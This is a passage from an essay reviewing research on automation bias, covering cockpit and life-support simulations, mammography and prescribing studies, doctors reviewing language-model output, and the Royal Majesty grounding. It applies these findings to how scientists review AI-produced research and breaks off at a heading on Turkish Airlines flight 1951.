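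A student who follows a wrong instruction from an automated aid may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the aid anyway. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving written scenarios to 200 other students. In one, the pilot of a twin-engine aircraft hears a bang and smells smoke. The flight computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport.

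On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the students' average was 0.01. Most went with whichever source was more reliable. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor produced averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people don't look at the other evidence, since people shown both sources have no general preference for the computer.

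That conclusion goes further than the scenarios allow. The text told students that the sources disagreed, and the experimenters checked that they had understood, so students didn't have to open the evidence or notice the conflict themselves. The results are good evidence against a general preference for machines among people who know there is a conflict, but they can't show which of those two steps goes wrong in practice. Although the average was zero, students in the aircraft scenario fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges.

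The scenarios did suggest another possible cause of commission errors, a preference for action. In the car and reactor stories, one source recommended stopping or shutting down and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. Students tended to side with whichever source recommended action. In the reactor story, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The aid in the flight experiment always recommended an action, while the gauges generally implied doing nothing or doing something else, so some of the apparent deference to the aid may have been a preference for action. That part may not carry over to reviewers of finished papers, who aren't facing an emergency.

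Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which information participants opened. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The first session lasted four and a half hours and was mostly training. After passing a test, the students returned for a second session. When a fault set off the alarm, they had to work out the cause from tank levels, flow readings and history graphs. Each stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then showed for ten seconds.

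Fourteen students worked without an aid throughout. The other 42 had an aid that diagnosed the fault and, depending on the version, also listed the right actions or carried them out. The experimenters told these students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and got the next one wrong.

Eighteen of the 42 aided students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students who worked without the aid identified the same fault correctly, so the problem wasn't too hard for people with this training. As in Skitka's experiment, the aid still helped on average. Over all 19 faults, aided students were right about 98% of the time and unaided students about 91%.

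Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened all the necessary readings but either didn't take in what they showed or didn't act on it.

Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The extra time could be a result of catching the error rather than its cause, since a person who notices that a reading doesn't fit will naturally stop to look at it.

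In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues traced commission errors to three sources. Some people check incompletely, some notice information that contradicts the automation but discount it, and some look at it without taking it in. Skitka's account covers only incomplete checking.

Over two hours with a correct aid, the students opened about 94% of the necessary evidence. This share didn't decline, though they did stop opening extra readings that were useful but not essential. They checked less when the check was harder, completing 98% of the steps when two readings were enough and 91% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart. Students with the most automated aid tended to open the readings but skip the interventions. The equivalent in research would be a reviewer who reads the code but doesn't run it with a changed input.

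### Pilots

Professional pilots make the same kinds of error. In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave airline-style crews in a simulator an engine problem with conflicting signs about which engine to shut down. Some crews had a paper checklist and others had an electronic one that reported the state of the aircraft's systems. With the electronic checklist, 75% of crews shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using paper. Skitka later based her aircraft scenario on this experiment.

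Mosier, Palmer and Degani suggested that crews gather less information when they can read the state of the system from the checklist instead of from the system itself. They gave the same warning about having crews perform the steps from memory, which involves no computer. The danger may therefore come from any procedure that crews can complete smoothly without checking the system itself. An AI-written summary of which tests passed could have the same effect by making it feel unnecessary to open the test results.

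Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of modern computerised airliners and included a false engine fire warning. Every pilot who faced it shut the engine down, although other indicators showed no fire. Ignoring a real fire can be far worse than losing a healthy engine, so a pilot who doubted the warning could still reasonably obey it, and the result isn't clear evidence of carelessness.

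When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, 67% remembered at least one supporting sign of fire that hadn't been there. They may have been sincere, since people often fill gaps in memory with what they expected to see. A reviewer who says they compared a figure with the data may be honestly mistaken in the same way.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied how pilots handle ice on an aircraft's wings or tail, which require different responses. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also showed what to do about it. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than the unaided group when the information was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. They sometimes followed a wrong display even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

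Wrong information did the most harm when it was presented as a command and when the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended status displays when an aid can't be perfectly reliable. By the same reasoning, an AI system that displays "these 12 measurements look unusual" would be safer than one that displays "delete these 12 measurements", because the reviewer still has to decide what to do.

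The evidence for this recommendation is mixed. Manzey and colleagues cite a command-and-control experiment that also found greater harm from wrong advice when the aid recommended a specific decision. But in their own experiment, 43% of students accepted the wrong diagnosis when the aid only diagnosed the fault, 50% when it also listed actions, and 36% when it carried them out. With 14 students in each group, these differences could easily be chance, and the groups were too small to detect a modest effect. Still, the results give no sign that the most automated aid misled people most.

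### Expertise, practice and the first failure

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments up to 2010 and concluded that novices and experts both show complacency and automation bias, and that simple practice doesn't cure complacency. They also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. That is a little too strong, because in one of Skitka's experiments, students who were taught about commission errors made fewer of them.

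These experiments don't show that experts are as vulnerable as novices, because the pilots and the students did different tasks and their error rates aren't directly comparable. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots handled wrong information better when they knew the type of icing, which suggests that knowledge of the specific problem helps even if general experience doesn't. A physicist who has done a similar calculation by hand may therefore review an AI's calculation much better than an equally senior physicist who hasn't.

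Working with an aid can also leave people less practised at the task itself. When Manzey and colleagues removed the aids for a final 40-minute block, students who had made their own repairs kept the oxygen level steadier than they had at the start, while students whose aid had made the repairs did slightly worse than at the start. All three aided groups could still diagnose faults, so the loss was limited to the part of the job that the aid had taken over.

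People seem to learn more from seeing an automated aid fail than from general practice. Some researchers describe a first-failure effect, in which people handle an aid's first failure badly and later ones better because the first prompts them to check. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changed people's trust and checking more than a run of correct advice did. In earlier experiments with the same simulator, 21% to 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had never seen the aid fail in training tended to check less.

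Other results suggest that failures after the first are dangerous too. In Skitka's experiment, 36 of 39 students followed at least two wrong instructions. In the 1993 monitoring experiment, people kept missing the routine's failures throughout their sessions when its reliability was constant.

The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that people learn from a failure only if they notice it. In the life-support simulation, a student who ordered the wrong repair saw the warning light stay red, but a student who pressed the wrong button in Skitka's experiment got no such signal. Skitka also found that students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. This could mean that noticing failures makes people careful, or that careful people notice more failures.

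A reviewer who approves a faulty analysis usually gets no signal of the mistake, much like a participant who pressed the wrong button in Skitka's experiment. A laboratory that wants its reviewers to learn from their mistakes therefore has to tell them which errors they missed.

### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if no machine advises them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). In other laboratory studies, untrained people have missed 40% or more of targets when targets appeared in 10% of images or fewer.

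Professionals also show the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies of trained radiologists and airport security officers, and others showing that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when these become rare. Targets are often rarer in practice than in the laboratory. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts their prevalence well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

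One explanation is that people change how much evidence they need before they report a target. Suppose each item gives a searcher an impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of normal items follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of targets follow an equally wide one centred on d, with both widths (standard deviations) equal to 1. If a fraction p of items are targets and the searcher wants to make as few mistakes as possible, they should report a target only when the impression exceeds

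d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d

When d = 3, targets are fairly easy to tell from non-targets. If half the items are targets, the threshold is 1.5 and the searcher misses 7% of the targets. If 5% are targets, the threshold is 2.48 and the searcher misses 30%. At 1%, the threshold is 3.03 and the searcher misses 51%. With the same eyesight and effort, the searcher becomes more reluctant to raise an alarm as targets get rarer, because most alarms would be false if the threshold stayed at 1.5.

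This policy minimises the number of mistakes, but it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss does 20 times as much harm, the best threshold at 1% prevalence falls to about 2.03, and the searcher misses only 17% of targets. A sensible searcher would therefore accept some of the increase in miss rates for rare errors, but the increase becomes a problem when the searcher gives misses too little weight. A research reviewer may well do that, since questioning a colleague's correct result is immediately embarrassing, while a missed error may never have consequences for them.

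Other explanations involve habit or wandering attention. People who have answered "nothing there" dozens of times may start to give that answer before they have finished looking. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If they are right, breaks and shorter sessions should help more than reminders of the harm a miss can do.

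The effect has been hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. This also produced more false alarms, which suggests that people became more willing to report a target but not necessarily better at seeing one.

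These experiments support Naito's remark that inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, but their participants looked at pictures for a few seconds. The effect should apply most to a reviewer who skims an AI-written analysis for anything that looks wrong. It should matter less when the check is a fixed procedure, such as running the code on a case with a known answer. The reviewer still has to decide to run the code, but faulty code will then give the wrong number no matter how rare errors are.

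### What differs when the output is research

In the cockpit experiments, checking took a glance or a few clicks, and the evidence showed clearly whether the automated advice was right. A reviewer may need a day to re-derive a formula, and may then be unsure whether the mistake is in the paper or in the derivation. Students missed wrong advice when checking took almost no effort, so it would be surprising if reviewers were more thorough when it takes a day. The experiments probably understate the problem in this respect.

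Competing tasks, however, are a reason to expect fewer missed errors in research review than in these experiments. A student tracking a target with a joystick couldn't put it down to study a gauge, while a researcher with a free afternoon is closer to the single-task condition, in which people caught nearly every failure.

The experiments were also too short to show whether checking keeps declining over months of approvals or levels off. The longest lasted two working days, including training, and the monitoring experiments found a decline within half an hour.

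The machines in these experiments gave a bare message, such as the name of a faulty valve. An AI system that writes a paper also supplies reasons, figures and answers to likely objections. Careful reviewers can use this extra material to test the paper more thoroughly, but it can also make the paper more persuasive to hurried reviewers. Cockpit experiments can't show which effect is larger.

Unaided people did very well on the problems where the aided groups made errors. They noticed 97% of Skitka's unannounced events, and 13 of 14 students correctly diagnosed the life-support fault. In research, experts miss many errors even without AI, as Schwartz's remark about checking a graduate student's work implies. Reviewers of AI-produced research could therefore miss a larger share of errors than these participants did, with a smaller share of those misses caused by AI.

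## Experiments with doctors who receive wrong AI advice

Medical experiments resemble research review more closely than the cockpit experiments do. Doctors judge cases from their own field, the evidence is often ambiguous, and in some newer studies an AI system writes a diagnosis or a whole letter. The experimenters know which advice is wrong because a biopsy or a later scan showed the correct answer, or because they planted the error.

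### Cancers the computer left unmarked

Computer-aided detection software marks places on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that might show cancer. In a British trial with 50 mammogram readers, one such program made no significant difference, on average, to how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled for further tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what readers did when the program missed a cancer, which had happened in only about 16 of the trial's 180 cases.

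The researchers asked 20 of the trial's readers to judge 60 new cases with the program's marks. Thirty of the patients had cancer, and the program had missed it in 20 of them. The readers did so badly that the researchers then gave the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers. The table shows how often each group recalled the patients who had cancer.

| Cancers | Readers with the program | Other readers without it |
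|---|---|---|
| 10 marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 with no marks | 21% | 46% |

The drop from 46% to 21% probably overstates the harm the program did. The researchers added the second group afterwards, so they couldn't assign readers at random. The readers with the program also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. That nine-point difference could be chance, but if it reflects a general difference between the groups, the missing marks account for only about 16 of the 25 points. Some of the cancers may also have been impossible to see. Without the six that experienced readers judged undetectable, the figures are 33% with the program and 54% without it, but only five unmarked cancers remain.

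The readers may have been following a habit that used to work. The program had missed about 30% of cancers in the trial and 67% in the new set, and the researchers deliberately didn't tell the readers about the change. Only ten readers returned the final questionnaire. Four of them thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful. A laboratory that moves an AI system from familiar problems to harder ones could put its reviewers in the same position.

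Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark could lead a reader to stop searching early or to dismiss something doubtful as harmless. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 cases alone and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%.

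On these cases, the readers fixed on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. This 6% drop seems too small to explain why detection almost halved, so false reassurance probably contributed more. However, this rate covers the whole image, so it doesn't show how long the readers looked at the cancer itself.

The same readers got better at clearing healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. The low scores the AI displayed may explain this surprising result. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read it alone, but only two did with the AI, although the AI had marked three places. Its highest score for any of those places was 35 out of 100, which a reader could easily take as reassurance. The order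 of the readings could also explain both results. Everyone read without the AI first, and readers who had simply become more reluctant to recall patients by the second round would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women.

### Experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists from automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images, and showed them a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

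| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are probably the best-known figures on automation bias in medicine. Every rating came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated 60% of the images correctly, wrong advice would account for 40 points of their 60-point gap and right advice for the other 20. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, notes that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they use a real product. The differences between the groups are more informative than the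 size of the gap, since all three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right.

Experience may protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. When the supposed AI suggested too high a category, the inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than the others did. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern in brain scans on which an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. But the experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study still missed many of the cancers that the AI didn't mark.

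This is plausible because an expert can look at a marked spot and recognise it as harmless, but has nothing to show them where to look in an unmarked image. A senior physicist might likewise reject a spurious effect that an AI system reports, yet overlook a missing term that the system doesn't flag. However, the groups were small, and none of these studies was designed to compare how the two kinds of error vary with experience.

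An AI can mislead reviewers even when they form their own opinion before seeing its advice. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested this with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. They made 30% of an AI system's recommendations wrong but plausible by shifting them one category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36% of these cases when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct answer for the wrong one in 34% when they saw it after making their own judgment. The 34% is a share of all the altered cases, including any in which the radiologist started out wrong, so the rate among those who started out right may be higher. The shifts were small, and people may be more willing to give up a close call than a firm conclusion.

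### Written diagnoses and drafted replies

Language models give doctors reasons as well as answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues. The 44 doctors in the trial had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

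Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on a scale that covered their reasoning as well as the diagnosis, and those given the partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If both groups did equally well on these, the second group named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. The errors therefore made the doctors much less accurate, but they still reached the right diagnosis most of the time.

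The trial shows that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the AI don't prevent deference. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helps. Both groups received AI advice, so it also can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to signing off a paper. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises their experiment, in which 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The doctors could edit each draft before sending it.

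On average, the 20 doctors missed the error in two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected them all. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the AI drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Since they missed errors in about 67%, they must have edited between a fifth and a third of the faulty drafts and sent them with the error still in place. An editing history can therefore give a false impression of careful review. A scientist who rewrites the introduction of an AI-written paper and softens two claims has read it, but may not have checked any of its numbers against the data.

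A doctor who writes a reply from scratch has to find out which drugs the patient takes before mentioning them, but a draft already names them, so the doctor has to decide to look them up. A scientist who receives a complete paper instead of a set of results to write up also has to decide to check the facts. Omissions are even harder to notice, because a draft that fails to tell a patient to seek urgent care may contain nothing false. Schwartz's AI-written physics paper had a similar fault when its uncertainty band left out a source of error.

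Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors writing replies without AI, so their experiment can't show how many errors the AI caused. Doctors who answer messages in a hurry also make mistakes without AI. But the experiment does show that a doctor's approval was weak evidence that a draft was safe.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without an AI chatbot. They felt more confident and found the work easier with the chatbot, even in cases where it had led them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

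### Whether harder checks produce more deference

The cockpit monitoring experiments of 1993 suggested that people with only one task catch nearly every failure. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the later literature and found automation bias in single tasks too. These tasks usually involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and checking the machine's answer was complicated. Reviewing a paper is much more like making a diagnosis, so having no other tasks may protect reviewers less than the 1993 results implied.

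Few of the studies in that review reported a significant difference from a control group, so its conclusion needed a direct test. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* with 120 medical students in their last two years of training. The students prescribed drugs for nine imaginary patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The system warned about that drug in some scenarios, gave no warnings in others, and in the rest did not flag it but warned against a safe drug. The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them against a built-in drug reference.

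| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Withheld the safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Unlike most of the medical experiments, this one compares wrong advice with no advice, and the same people worked under all three conditions. It confirms that both omission and commission errors occur. The alerts were also useful enough that a system like this reduces the total number of errors as long as it goes wrong in fewer than about a third of scenarios, assuming the two kinds of error are equally bad and people keep behaving in the same way.

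To vary the difficulty, the researchers included three drugs in some scenarios, and eight drugs and more facts about the patient in others. This made no significant difference to how often wrong alerts misled the students. Students who received wrong alerts missed 79% of the dangerous drugs in the simple scenarios and 75% in the complex ones. But students without alerts also did about equally well in both, missing 46% and 48%, so the complex scenarios weren't much harder to get right.

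The students did check differently in simple and complex scenarios. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the system's logs to see when students opened the drug reference. Those who opened it spent 34% of their time reading it in the simple scenarios and 20% in the complex ones. Typical scenarios lasted 2 minutes 45 seconds and 5 minutes 25 seconds, so this was very roughly 55 and 63 seconds of reading. The complex scenarios had almost three times as many drugs to check, but students spent only slightly longer checking them, although the experiment set no time limit.

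People seem to do a fixed amount of checking, so they check longer work less thoroughly. If scientists behave in the same way, a 60-page AI-written analysis will get about as much checking as a 20-page one. Yet the students seem to have chosen sensibly what to check, since they opened the entry for the dangerous drug about as often in the complex scenarios as in the simple ones. That could explain why their errors didn't increase. Choosing well depended on knowing enough pharmacology to suspect the right drug, and a reviewer who doesn't know where an analysis is likely to go wrong can't be selective in this way.

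Even among students who looked up the safe drug that the system had warned against, 46% still withheld it. In a separate analysis, students who missed dangerous drugs were under less mental load than those who caught them. This seems to conflict with Lyell and Coiera's suggestion that high load leads to automation bias, but how demanding a task is differs from how hard a person works at it, and people may respond to a demanding check by putting in less effort.

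Other studies disagree on whether doctors are more likely to follow wrong advice when cases are harder. Lyell and colleagues cite an experiment by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt in which harder cases made general practitioners less accurate on their own, but no more likely to follow wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved doctors' results overall but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a report that automation bias is especially strong when cases are ambiguous, when the disease is rare, or when doctors are short of time.

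Ambiguity may matter more than the amount of material. The drug reference in the prescribing experiment gave a clear answer to anyone who read it properly, however many drugs were on the list. But a pathologist may still be unsure about a difficult tissue sample after a long look, and the AI's opinion can then sway the diagnosis. Much AI-produced research has both problems, and they call for different remedies. More time would help a reviewer who has too many simple comparisons to make, but it would do less for one who has studied the statistical model and still can't tell whether it is appropriate.

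### The overall size of the effect

In a 2012 systematic review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled results from studies of clinical decision support and estimated that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice (95% confidence interval: 11% to 44%). By that estimate, doctors who got 30% of a set of cases wrong on their own would get about 38% wrong with wrong advice.

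That effect is much smaller than the headline figures from mammography suggest, partly because it is a ratio. In the prescribing experiment, students missed 49% of dangerous drugs without alerts and 78% with wrong alerts, a relative increase of 58%. But only 7% withheld the safe drug without an alert, while 64% did so with a wrong one, nearly nine times as many. When unaided people already make many mistakes, wrong advice can't multiply them by much. A single average over such different tasks is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a particular laboratory, though it does support the view that the effect is real and not confined to one experiment.

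High rates of deference in experiments also don't mean that doctors defer as often at work, because the experimenters had to make the machines fail far more often than a hospital would tolerate. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary drug treatment. They caught most of the errors, but not nearly enough to make their approval a reliable safeguard.

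### Ignoring good advice

Failing to use good AI advice can be as harmful as following bad advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. The median score per case was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92% on the cases.

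On this set of cases, a doctor who rubber-stamped the model's answers without reading them would have done better than most of the doctors who used it thoughtfully.

It is less clear that the doctors rejected good advice. The 92% came from a prompt that the researchers had carefully developed, while the doctors wrote their own. Nine of the 25 doctors with access had used the model at most once before, and some may never have seen the answer that scored so well. The scoring also gave points for listing findings for and against each possible diagnosis, which favors a model that writes long, complete answers. The researchers ran the model only three times on six cases, so its estimated lead over unaided doctors, 16 percentage points, has a confidence interval of 2 to 30.

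Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) provide stronger evidence of automation neglect in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, so they knew the radiologists had seen the advice. They then compared each radiologist's change of opinion with the change the AI's track record justified. On average, the predictions did not improve the diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated its predictions as independent of their own judgments, although both came from the same image.

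*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* found that radiologists' performance without AI was a poor predictor of how much they gained from it, so picking better radiologists may not solve the problem. Those who were better without AI were generally still better with it.

### How the same person can do both

It may seem contradictory that doctors both follow bad advice and ignore good advice, but a single habit can produce both. Suppose a doctor combines her own opinion with the AI's according to

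final odds = own odds × S^w

S is the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more likely the AI is to report a disease when it is present than when it is absent. The weight w is 1 if the doctor uses that evidence fully and less than 1 if she gives it too little weight. If S is 9 and she gives the evidence half the weight it deserves, then w = 0.5 and S^w = 3.

In the first case, she has studied the image and thinks the odds are 4 to 1 against disease. Using the AI's evidence fully would bring the odds to 9 to 4 in favour, or a 69% chance of disease. Because she gives that evidence half weight, she arrives at odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance, and overrules the AI, which is automation neglect if the AI was right.

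In the second case she has no opinion of her own, because the image is ambiguous or because she hasn't looked carefully. Her odds are 1 to 1, and the AI's report, even at half weight, moves them to 3 to 1, or 75%, so she follows it whether it is right or wrong. She still trusts the AI less than she should, although an observer would think she trusts it too much. If she could have learned more by looking further, her mistake was to stop too soon.

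Reviewers of AI-produced research will often be in the second position. They open a finished analysis without having done their own, so moderate trust in the AI is enough for them to accept it. They may be in the first position when a result contradicts something they have believed for years. Telling them to trust AI less would make the second mistake a little less common and the first more common. Giving them time to form their own view would help prevent the second mistake, though Pesapane's radiologists show that people can also abandon a view they have already formed.

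Doctors can also misjudge AI advice by treating it as independent of their own judgment. If a radiologist and an AI system both react to the same shadow, the AI's agreement adds little evidence, but it feels like confirmation. A doctor who overlooks this can give the AI too much weight when it agrees with her and too little when it disagrees. Scientists who share an AI system's assumptions, perhaps because both learned them from the same literature, could be reassured in the same way.

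Experience with a machine can also teach people to distrust its warnings while still trusting it when it flags nothing. The program in Alberdi and colleagues' study put about two marks on each case, and most were false alarms. Readers in the trial could see that many of the marks were false, but a cancer that both the reader and the program missed would have gone unnoticed. Doctors also override many drug alerts in ordinary practice. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* found that radiologists took a program's false alarm rate into account when it reported cancer but not when it reported none. Ignoring that rate when the program reports no cancer is nearly right, since the reliability of a clear result depends mainly on how many cancers the program misses, but the miss rate is much harder to learn on the job. An AI system that screens papers for errors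 could have the same effect on editors, who would soon tire of its false alarms while still treating an unflagged paper as sound.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly, it is usually better to give a case either to a person or to the AI than to both. Some radiologists already come close to leaving cases to the AI. *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* reports a survey in which 40% of respondents said they never overrule BoneXpert, a program that estimates the maturity of a child's bones from an X-ray and rejects images it can't read reliably. Patients lose nothing by this if the program is accurate enough, but the radiologist's signature isn't a second check. BoneXpert's developers could test it on a narrow task that doctors perform repeatedly. AI often has no comparable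 track record on a new scientific analysis, so a laboratory has much less reason to assume that its reviewers can safely defer to the AI.

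## Case reports of accidents and failed sign-offs

Doctors in an experiment know that no patient will suffer if they miss an error. Accident investigators and courts examine errors that nobody planted and people who stood to lose their licences or their lives. They can also find out how much work the approver had and what the employer wanted from the approval, which an experimenter sets in advance.

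### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket. Its officers thought they were about 17 miles away, in a deep-water shipping lane. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

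About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known position, the compass heading and the speed. The estimate didn't account for the wind and current pushing the ship west. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed two small abbreviations, SOL and DR. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers hadn't programmed the autopilot to read that mark. For the next 33 hours the autopilot steered by the estimate, and the map on the bridge showed the ship on course.

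The master required the officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. But they took the positions from the GPS, so the chart would have agreed with the map wherever the ship was. An alarm was also supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS was using dead reckoning too, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed readings, and they agreed. Comparing the numbers in an AI-written paper with a summary table that the same AI produced is the same kind of check.

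A second, independent receiver in the chart room used Loran-C, a system of radio stations on land, and showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. Comparing the two receivers would have taken a short walk and perhaps a minute. Officers could also have pressed a button to display the water depth, or widened the radar's range from 6 to 12 miles, which would have shown Nantucket. The depth alarm was still at zero, its harbour setting. At its usual setting of three metres, it might have warned them 40 minutes before the grounding.

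The NTSB thought the officers may have stopped using a second source because the GPS had worked well for years. Earlier GPS failures had usually set off the position alarm and made the radar map jump about, so a silent alarm and a steady map were reassuring. Company instructions required officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes but did not specify a method. The second officer, who was on watch at the end, considered Loran-C a backup in case the GPS failed, but it could serve that purpose only if someone noticed the failure.

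The chief officer testified that he compared the receivers' position readings at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, since the ship was probably more than ten miles off course by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate comparisons. He may have sincerely remembered what he expected to see, like the simulator pilots who recalled signs of a fire when there had been no such signs.

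During the last few hours, the officers also had evidence that contradicted the map. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar about where he expected the one at the entrance to the shipping lane, but it was a different buoy, some 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The second officer never saw the next buoy. Lookouts reported red lights that shouldn't have been visible from the lane, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer acknowledged the reports without acting on them.

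The master had repeatedly asked whether his officers had seen the buoys, which was a sensible way to get independent confirmation. But the second officer said he had seen the second buoy only because the GPS showed the ship on track, so the master mistook a repeat of the GPS position for an eyewitness report. A laboratory head who asks whether someone has checked an AI's derivation could be misled in the same way, and would do better to ask to see the check.

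### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

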